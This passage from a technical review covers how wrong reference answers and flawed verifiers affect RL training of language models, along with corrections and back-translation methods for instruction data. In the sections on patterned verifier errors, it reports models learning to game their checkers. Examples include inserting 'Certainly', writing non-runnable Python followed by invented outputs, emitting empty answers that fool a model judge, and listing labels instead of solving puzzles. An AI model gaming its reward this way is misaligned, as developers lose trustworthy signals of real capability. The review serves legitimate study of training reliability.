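None of the five methods beat plain GRPO on the same noisy data by more than two points on every benchmark at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data. This is unsurprising, because none of them can identify which reference answers are wrong. PGFC is the most similar to the corrected losses for preference labels, but it assumes that errors are random, and knowing that half of the answers are wrong doesn't show whether a particular answer, such as "Sydney", is wrong.

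### Human errors in database queries

The mathematics experiments used errors that a model made. To test ordinary human errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results.

They drew 600 training items at random. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third settled any disagreement. Of the 600 items, 372 (62%) needed correcting. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original versions and on the corrected ones, and tested them on a separate set whose errors other people had fixed. Models trained on the uncorrected data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected data, which the abstract gives as 5–12%.

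This is strong evidence for paying to correct data, and it held across five models, including Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen models. PGFC again gave no consistent improvement, and models trained with it remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

It is weaker evidence about whether the question or the reference answer was at fault. Zhu and Kang attribute many errors in such datasets to ambiguous questions. If a user asks for the "top customers", one person may write a query for the most orders and another for the most money spent. Either query could be a reasonable reference answer, and rewriting the question would remove the error as effectively as rewriting the query.

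### Why a coin toss can raise a score

Under random rewards, each response is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change the model. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the response's advantage, w is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and clip holds w between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a positive advantage stops having any effect once the token's probability has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so nothing stops its rise. A negative advantage does stop affecting it, at 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to make common tokens more common.

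When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance. In the abstract of their revised paper, from February 2026, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping bias and say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Clipping explains why random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits, but not why this leads to correct answers. Shao and colleagues found one helpful habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before RL training, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 35.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any RL training.

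Other models behave differently. The same opening sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo-2 already wrote code 98% of the time and was much less accurate when it did. Spurious rewards rarely helped either family.

Memorised test problems could be another reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random and incorrect rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It argues that Qwen's pretraining data contained benchmark problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Shao and colleagues report a result consistent with memorisation. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data, correct reference answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed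 accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Memorisation may not be the only reason spurious rewards help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) acknowledges signs of contamination in Qwen2.5-Math but offers a mathematical model in which spurious rewards can help even without contamination. It also finds that clipping under such rewards makes a model more certain of its outputs, but that this is not enough to improve accuracy.

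*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates some of these factors by replacing the questions with random tokens and assigning rewards at random, so neither contained any mathematics. The results still differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. The instruction seems to have brought out a way of working that the model already had, which random updates could then strengthen. This difference appeared in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

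### Why Qwen results may not carry over

If tolerance of noisy rewards depends on prior skill, results on Qwen models will overstate it for models with weaker preparation. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, using mathematics, science, and graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. They replaced a share of the reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those from clean data up to 30% noise. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science up to 70%, but Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles deteriorated once noise reached 50%.

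Llama's rewards during training looked almost the same at every noise rate, so a developer watching only those rewards would have missed the problem. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama often reached rewarded answers through steps that didn't support them, which suggests it was memorising answers.

They also showed that the difference isn't inherent to the model family. After they continued pretraining a small Llama model on mathematics and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, it could learn from noisy rewards where it had previously failed. The fine-tuning was necessary, and the extra pretraining made the improvement larger. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same prompts did not work.

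This weakness affects both sides of the dispute. Zhu and Kang ran all their mathematics experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so other models may lose more than the 1.5 points it lost at 10% noise.

### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

In RLVR, the share of wrong reference answers can be very different from the share of wrong rewards. When a reference answer is wrong, only the responses that match it and the correct responses get wrong rewards. All other responses are wrong and correctly get a reward of 0.

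The difference is largest when a model labels hard problems for itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers a problem many times and its most common answer serves as the reference label. In one case, 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. All of the wrong rewards came from the 63% of problems with wrong labels, so if each problem had the same number of responses, about 13% of the rewards on those problems were wrong.

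Suppose a model gives 16 responses to a hard problem. Two agree on a wrong answer, which becomes the label, and the other 14 give 14 different wrong answers. The label is wrong, but 14 of the 16 rewards are right.

Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. In this example, each of the two matching responses has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so training encourages only a wrong answer. If the verifier had rejected all 16 responses, every reward would have been correct, but the model would have learned nothing from them. The 92% figure shows that wrong labels often leave most rewards correct, but the remaining 8% may still matter.

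The damage grows as more of the model's responses give the same wrong answer. If half of the responses give that answer and a fifth are correct, 70% of the rewards are wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each problem and grouped the answers by how often they appeared. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately common answers could be right or wrong, and they were a major source of wrong rewards.

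### The model's own mistakes and random flips

Suppose a model makes the same counting mistake on 40 questions out of 100 and answers the other 60 correctly. If its own answers are used as the reference answers, training rewards the mistake on all 40 questions. If the reference answers are correct but the rewards on 40 randomly chosen questions are flipped, training rewards the mistake on only about 16 of those questions and penalises it on the other 24 or so. The noise rate is 40% in both cases, but with random flips training still penalises the mistake more often than it rewards it.

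Training a model on its own mistakes creates what Zhu and Kang call a confirmation bias loop. Average rewards during training were 149% higher with the wrong reference answers than with clean data, because the model already tended to give those answers. The model also became more certain of its outputs and explored less. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Its responses on AIME averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after clean training.

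On any one question, however, flipping the reward does more harm than a wrong reference answer, because it rewards every wrong response and penalises every right one. If rewards were flipped on every question, the model would learn to avoid correct answers. Random flips are milder only because most questions are not flipped.

The published score losses don't yet show a large difference at moderate noise rates. Flipping 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points in Lv and colleagues' experiments, while replacing 50% of reference answers with the model's mistakes lowered it by about 3 points in Zhu and Kang's. The models and algorithms differed, and Lv and colleagues compared peak scores. Training on the remaining correct answers may also have penalised some of the same mistakes, which wouldn't happen if a model labelled all of its own data.

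Yang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, although they compare active with inactive wrong answers rather than comparing either with flips. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. The inactive wrong answers were strings that the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers that it had just given.

| Share of wrong reference answers | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
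|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 on mathematics and 27.7 on other subjects. Training with 90% inactive noise still improved it a great deal, although only 80 problems had usable answers. Training with 90% active noise made it worse than before. At 50%, the two kinds of noise harmed mathematics performance almost equally, and their effects differed mainly on subjects outside the training data.

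The collapse in Zhu and Kang's experiment seems not to fit this pattern, since a model would rarely produce the random whole numbers used as reference answers. Zhu and Kang don't explain the collapse, but two differences from Yang's inactive noise may matter. First, none of the reference answers was right, so the model had no clean questions to learn from. Second, a random number can match a response by accident. If the model's 16 responses contain five different whole numbers in the range, the chance that one of them is the reference answer is 1 in 200. If a single response matches, its advantage is almost 3.9, far more than a correct answer gets on a question the model usually answers correctly. Training would then consist mostly of large updates towards answers that matched by accident.

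### Replacing reference answers during training

Yang and colleagues replace wrong reference answers, whereas the corrections that failed for Zhu and Kang changed the algorithm and kept those answers. They noticed that early in training, the model improves on wrongly labelled problems about as fast as on correctly labelled ones, because what it learns from one problem helps with others. Their method, online label refinement, replaces a reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has become steadily more frequent and has also been the most common over earlier rounds.

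With half of the reference answers wrong, the method raised the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 under active noise and from 36.1 to 44.9 under inactive noise. Using majority votes instead of reference answers gave 36.9, slightly better than training on the half-wrong answers without the method. With 90% active noise, the score with the method was only 25.1, barely above the untrained model's, because the method needs enough correct answers to make the model's majority votes reliable.

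## Verifiers that err at random and verifiers that err in a pattern

A verifier can be wrong even when its reference answer is right. For example, it may reject "Canberra, ACT" when the reference answer is "Canberra", or pass a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover. The harm depends largely on whether the model can learn to trigger the mistake.

### The reward gap under random errors

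Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong responses and rejects a share b of right ones, and chance alone decides which ones. A right response then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them would be 1 with a perfect verifier. Here it is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

J is known in statistics as Youden's index. When a and b both equal e, J is 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which random flips weaken preference labels.

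If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.75. The right answer, "Canberra", earns 0.8 on average and the wrong answer, "Sydney", earns 0.05, so training still clearly favours "Canberra". If the verifier instead accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of right ones, J is −0.1. "Canberra" then earns 0.5 on average and "Sydney" earns 0.6, so training makes the model worse, and more training makes the decline more certain.

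### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to a model trained with GRPO. In their simplest case, the model gives either a right or a wrong answer to a prompt, and the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

−η (J/s) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides the direction, because η, s and the terms in p are all positive. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps.

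They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping unit test results at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
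| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J throughout. But at the same J, accuracy was lower with false positives (14.6%) than with false negatives (16.0%). This may be because GRPO divides by s, which makes the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one J/s. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the verifier that makes only false negatives rewards about 4% of responses, so s is small and J/s is about 1.5. The verifier that makes only false positives rewards 74% of responses, and J/s is about 0.7. With groups of eight responses, as in these experiments, the difference is smaller (roughly 0.75 against 0.60) but in the same direction.

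For a model that is usually right, the comparison reverses. This may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives did more damage than false positives. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and they probably solve that dataset's school-level arithmetic problems far more often than Qwen2.5-3B solved the Python problems.

Rad and colleagues link their result to a different part of the theory. They predict that late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and only 1/t if there are some, where t is the number of steps. That would favour the verifier with only false positives, which did worse in the runs. But the runs ended with the model still failing most problems, so they provide little evidence about late training.

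### Whether more training makes up for the noise

Every noisy run with a positive J ended below the clean one. In theory these runs would eventually catch up, though Rad and colleagues take no position on whether they would. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close the gap by using more compute to sample more responses to each prompt, but the gap persisted and the returns diminished sharply. Sampling more responses isn't the same as training for longer, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it's discouraging for anyone hoping to save money on the verifier.

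The theory also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the usual penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy too, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves. If the penalty has strength β and the algorithm skips the division by s, training eventually multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). For a model that starts at 20% accuracy with β = 1/3, a perfect verifier (J = 1) raises accuracy to about 83%. With J = 0.5, accuracy levels off at about 53% however long training lasts, because the average reward gap between right and wrong answers is halved while the penalty stays the same.

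The arrangement of the errors matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. When they corrupted the rewards of whole groups of responses, the validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free run with up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points at 30%. But flipping only 10% of individual rewards reduced performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

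A likely reason is that when the model answers a prompt correctly eight times out of eight, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards identical, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight changes. A single flip penalizes a correct answer with an advantage of −2.65.

### Planting errors in a correct verifier

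Real checkers rarely err at random, so Egashira and colleagues studied patterned errors as well, using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so they could plant one error at a time and track the model's true accuracy. They trained two main models for 500 steps on fresh problems, with these results on 500 new ones:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
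| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
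| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random noise and patterned false negatives mostly delayed learning. OLMo's 80.0% is a real loss, though, and shows that a delay can still reduce final performance when training has a fixed length. A patterned false negative does limited harm because the model can learn to avoid it. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector err. Both then learned arithmetic.

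When the verifier rewarded responses containing "Certainly", the models learned to open with the word and then reason mostly as before. Once nearly every response contains the word, nearly every response earns 1, so the advantages vanish and learning stops. By then the false-positive rate has risen to almost 1, so J has fallen to almost 0.

With "python", the models wrote Python-like code, which they couldn't run, followed by an invented output, instead of just adding the word to an ordinary answer. The verifier rewarded this every time, so training didn't push the models back towards correct arithmetic.

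### Why the initial error rate misled

Egashira and colleagues traced the difference between a plateau and a collapse to two properties of the trigger: how often it appears before training, and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to the responses containing the trigger. Suppose four of eight responses are right, so that each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears in three right responses and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +0.5, or −0.5 if the counts are reversed.

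They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
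| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of good working, so they spread along with it and training reached a plateau. The last two were about equally bad signs, but only one ruined the model, which learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The other, "Let me verify", did no visible harm because it was about half as common at the start, and the correct part of the reward eliminated it before it could spread.

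The error rate before training was a poor guide to how much harm these verifiers would do. The one that rejected all English answers was wrong about nearly every correct answer at first, but the models recovered. The "python" verifier had a very low false-positive rate at first. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random gives a much higher rate, but it lowered Qwen's score by only about 3 points.

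In the clearest comparison, Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted approximate answers and halved its range of accepted errors, so that it accepted only answers on one side of the right one. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, especially to OLMo. A symmetrical range is centred on the right answer, whereas a one-sided range rewards a model for aiming too high or too low.

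Triggers that work only some of the time are less dangerous. When "python" earned a false reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. A right answer still earned a reward of 1 every time, so its average reward was higher than the trigger's.

These results come from simple errors planted in one kind of arithmetic, although OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern. The outcome depends on the model as well as the verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so it never encountered the error.

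### What the rewards cannot reveal

The verifier's error rate can change during training, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't, in general, detect the change from the training record. Suppose a verifier accepts both "Canberra" and "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. The prompts, responses, rewards and model weights would be the same if Sydney were the capital. No method that uses only this record can identify which accepted answer is wrong, and none can be guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer without sometimes making right ones rarer too.

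The proof covers methods that must work whatever the truth is. A rising reward alone is not evidence of progress, but a person who reads the responses brings knowledge from outside the record and would probably notice an invented program output.

They also work out when the share of accepted responses that are wrong will grow. One effect always increases this share, and it gets stronger as the share rises because accepted errors contribute more to each update. The other is a side effect of learning correct answers, and it can make accepted errors more or less common. If it reduces them enough to outweigh the first effect, their share shrinks, much as "let me verify" faded in OLMo.

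### How often real verifiers err

Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. That gives a J of about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics, and accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers on general science questions.

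False negatives are also common during training. *TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 20% of responses on average. Early in training, the checker rejected every response to 50% of the prompts, while a language model did so for 35%. For the 15% of prompts where they differed, the model being trained had solved the problem but received no credit.

Many of these errors come from the checker's settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests for them by rewriting a reference answer in a mathematically identical form, so any rejection must be a mistake. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. One checker also gave false positives in a pattern, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

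A more serious weakness of some model-based verifiers is that they accept responses with no solution in them if the text has certain surface features. Larger models aren't reliably safer. A model can happen to produce such features during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a model as judge in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Rule-based checkers can also err in a pattern. In one set of logic puzzles, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were correct. Some models learned to list the labels instead of inferring the rule.

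### Leaky tests that did little harm

Unit tests err in the opposite direction from answer checkers, since a wrong program can pass a short list of tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect on training and registered the main analyses in advance. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task from a later project. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

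The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks, all scored with the extra tests. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand.

The result is reassuring, but training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. There was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce, and a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

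Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 48% of them, about 1,350, were faulty. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests or their time limits. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so training encouraged only programs that had failed them.

Yet the models didn't learn to produce more of these faulty programs. The faulty share of rewarded programs stayed flat, and it didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, though one of those tests could have missed a moderate rise. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed faulty programs differed.

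These false positives are systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition, because the tests accept the same wrong program every time. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is no use on the next, so the models had no general exploit like "Certainly" to learn. Wrong SFT responses also did more harm when their errors shared a pattern.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would get bad rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of bad rewards during training. The method works here because the errors didn't grow during training. A similar check of the "python" verifier would have found few errors.

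### Good enough or destructive

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* appeared within weeks of each other in 2026. Gupta and Joshi attribute the papers' different results to the kind of noise. The first paper's encouraging result comes from random flips, while the second's discouraging result comes from wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

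That is probably right, but the papers' titles also differ more than their results do. Zhu and Kang found their large losses at high noise rates. At 10% noise, the loss was 1.5 points, about as much as Plesner and colleagues found at 20% to 30%, on a different task and measure. Plesner and colleagues also tried real models as verifiers. The best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one, so some imperfect verifiers are clearly not good enough.

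Gupta and Joshi attribute another conflict between results to the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered performance by up to 30.7 points, but they trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and without clipping.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. The results may not hold for other model families. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' flipping experiment when J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

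### Which corrections work on which errors

If errors are random and their rates are known, a simple formula removes them on average. Replace each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, an accepted response now gets a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.07. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07, or 1, for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The corrected rewards vary more as J shrinks, which makes training less stable.

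GRPO's advantage computation cancels any correction that shifts and scales all rewards alike, so the correction has to be applied after the advantages are computed. Egashira and colleagues describe one such method, by Cai and colleagues, as effectively a change in learning rate.

A second method by Cai and colleagues, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, b. It gives each accepted response a weight of b and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − b). If b is 0.2, the average weight of a right answer is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average weight of a wrong answer is −J, whatever a is, so training makes only wrong answers less likely. A developer can estimate b during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected responses to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier rejected answers in certain formats, this correction raised the score from 20.4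 to 31.2.

Gains with real verifiers are smaller. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled data, and their correction raised scores by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers. According to the survey, nobody has tested either of Cai and colleagues' corrections on false positives that a model can learn to trigger. There is little reason to expect either to work, because the rate of these errors changes as the model learns.

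False negatives can be reduced more directly by checking rejected answers again. *TinyV* uses a small model for this, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. The second verifier can introduce false positives, and according to the survey, nobody has reported how many. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how much it will improve the trained model. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

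*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from rejections when a verifier's rejections are reliable but its acceptances aren't. False positives then receive no reward. The drawback is that the model learns what to avoid but not what to do instead.

Correcting errors that a model can exploit seems to require some source of truth outside the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier for one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required the correct verifier for one step in two. In most cases the trigger remained, and the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Moya and colleagues audit some accepted responses and use the results to adjust each update. In a test with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

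Repairing the verifier is sometimes the easier option. Zhang estimates that fixing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives. Retraining a judge on its known weaknesses prevented the collapses into empty output, but a fresh search found new inputs that it wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

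## Pipelines that write a prompt to fit an existing response

Most pipelines for making SFT data start with a prompt and have a person or a model answer it. Others start with an existing text and have a model write a prompt that the text would answer. The text is usually human writing, though hindsight relabelling uses a model's own failed responses. The developer assumes that a machine-written prompt can be rough as long as the response is sound.

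### Back-translation

The idea comes from machine translation, where text in a single language is plentiful but translated pairs are scarce. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) wanted to train an English-to-German system on German news that had no English version. They used a German-to-English system to translate the news into English, then added the new pairs to their genuine ones, a method called back-translation. In the new pairs, the English source was machine-made but the German target was written by people. The score on a 2015 test set rose from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU.

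Pairing the German with an empty placeholder instead raised the score by only 0.4. Too many placeholders made the network stop relying on the source. The models Hewitt and colleagues trained on empty prompts had already learned the link between prompt and response in pretraining, but this network had to learn it from the pairs.

The quality of the machine-made sources mattered surprisingly little. Sennrich and colleagues tried three versions of the German-to-English system, which scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3 BLEU. The English-to-German systems trained on their output scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6.

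Deliberately damaging the source sentences can help. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) added 24 million back-translated pairs to 5.2 million genuine ones and compared several ways of producing the English source sentences.

| Machine-made sources | Average BLEU on five test sets |
|---|---|
| None added | 31.0 |
| Likeliest translation, found by beam search | 31.8 |
| The same, with words deleted, masked and moved | 33.4 |
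| Words sampled from the model's predictions | 33.5 |

The paper's explanation is that beam search produces very regular sentences, which are easy to fit and so teach the model less. Sampling produced more varied source sentences, but some contained phrases with no counterpart in the German, such as "Mr President".

With only 80,000 genuine pairs, sampling did worse than beam search. With so little data, the system that produced the sources scored only 13.5 BLEU, and sampling made its output even worse. He et al. also found that noisy sources did harm when the dataset was small, at 100,000 pairs.

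The same paper measured how much improvement is lost when the source is machine-made but the target stays the same. The researchers started with 640,000 genuine pairs and added the rest of their corpus, using either its real English or back-translated English. The back-translated version gave 83% of the improvement from real English on news and 67% on a mixed test set.

### Guessing the instruction behind a web page

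Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, applied the idea to instructions. They treated a passage from the web as the response and had a model guess the instruction. Their method has five steps:

1. Take 3,200 instruction–response pairs written by people. Fine-tune LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, on them in reverse, so that it reads a response and writes an instruction.
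2. Cut web pages into 502,000 self-contained passages and have the reversed model write an instruction for each one.
3. Fine-tune another copy of LLaMA on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate each new pair from 1 to 5.
4. Train a new model on the human pairs and the top-rated new ones.
5. Have that model rate all the new pairs again, keep the best, and train the final model on them and the human pairs.

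The second round of ratings kept 41,821 pairs, or one in twelve. On AlpacaEval, the 65-billion-parameter version won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Guanaco, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from the same human dataset, won 71.8%.

### Training without the ratings

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the new pairs without selecting the best. Adding more of them didn't make the model better at following instructions, and sometimes made it worse when they left out the human pairs. When they kept only the top-rated new pairs, the model continued to improve as they added more.

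Mismatched pairs are a likely problem. In one published example, the passage is a sports-coaching company's description of its own programmes. In the instruction generated for it, the owner of such a company asks what to include in materials for parents. The passage reads like the finished leaflet, so it doesn't answer the question. Near misses like this may do more harm than random mismatches, because a model can learn from them to write about the topic instead of answering the question.

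But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mismatches. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to both the guessed instructions and the uneven quality of web text, and their rating scale combines the two. A pair gets 1 if the answer is off-topic or contains advertising or navigation text. A complete and helpful answer gets only 3 if it reads like a blog post. The selection therefore removed unsuitable responses as well as mismatches, and either could have caused the failure.

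The selection was also often wrong. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and rated a fifth of them high quality. Of the pairs that the first model selected, 44% were high quality, though that figure is based on only about ten pairs. The share was 52% for the second model and 88% for GPT-4. If the sample is representative, training worked when about half of the pairs were not high quality and failed when four fifths were not.

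Even the selected pairs, used alone, did not outperform human-written pairs in the same kind of training. The large gains came from combining the two.

### Why good writing can be a bad response

Even perfect guesses at the instructions wouldn't solve the problem. Let p(x|y) be the probability that a response y answers a prompt x, as opposed to some other prompt, and suppose the reversed model knows it exactly. If w(y) is how often the text y appears on the web, an ideal learner trained on the resulting pairs will answer prompt x with y at the rate

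q(y|x) = p(x|y) w(y) / Σ p(x|y′) w(y′)

where the sum runs over all texts y′. Suppose a question about Canberra fits two texts equally well, a direct answer and a rambling forum post, and the web has nine such posts for every direct answer. The learner will write the forum post 90% of the time, although every prompt was right. Translation mostly avoids this problem because a translator of news is supposed to write like the news.

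Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, give a real example. The instruction guessed from a web page asks when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe. The page starts with a notice that the reader is browsing a tag archive, followed by congratulations to a conductor on an award, and only then gives the date. A person wrote the page and it contains the answer, but it would be a strange reply from an assistant.

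Li and colleagues reduced this problem by tagging the prompts. They added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" to the human pairs and "Answer with knowledge from web search" to the web pairs, so the model could learn the two styles separately. With both tags in the test prompt, the win rate was 66.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model trained and tested without tags. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points.

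Choosing better texts isn't enough either. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected web documents on the humanities and social sciences using 12 quality criteria, then had a model polish them. As a baseline, they used these documents to reproduce LongForm, an earlier method that pairs human text with a guessed instruction. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on the result lowered its average score across eight skills from 50.7 to 37.6.

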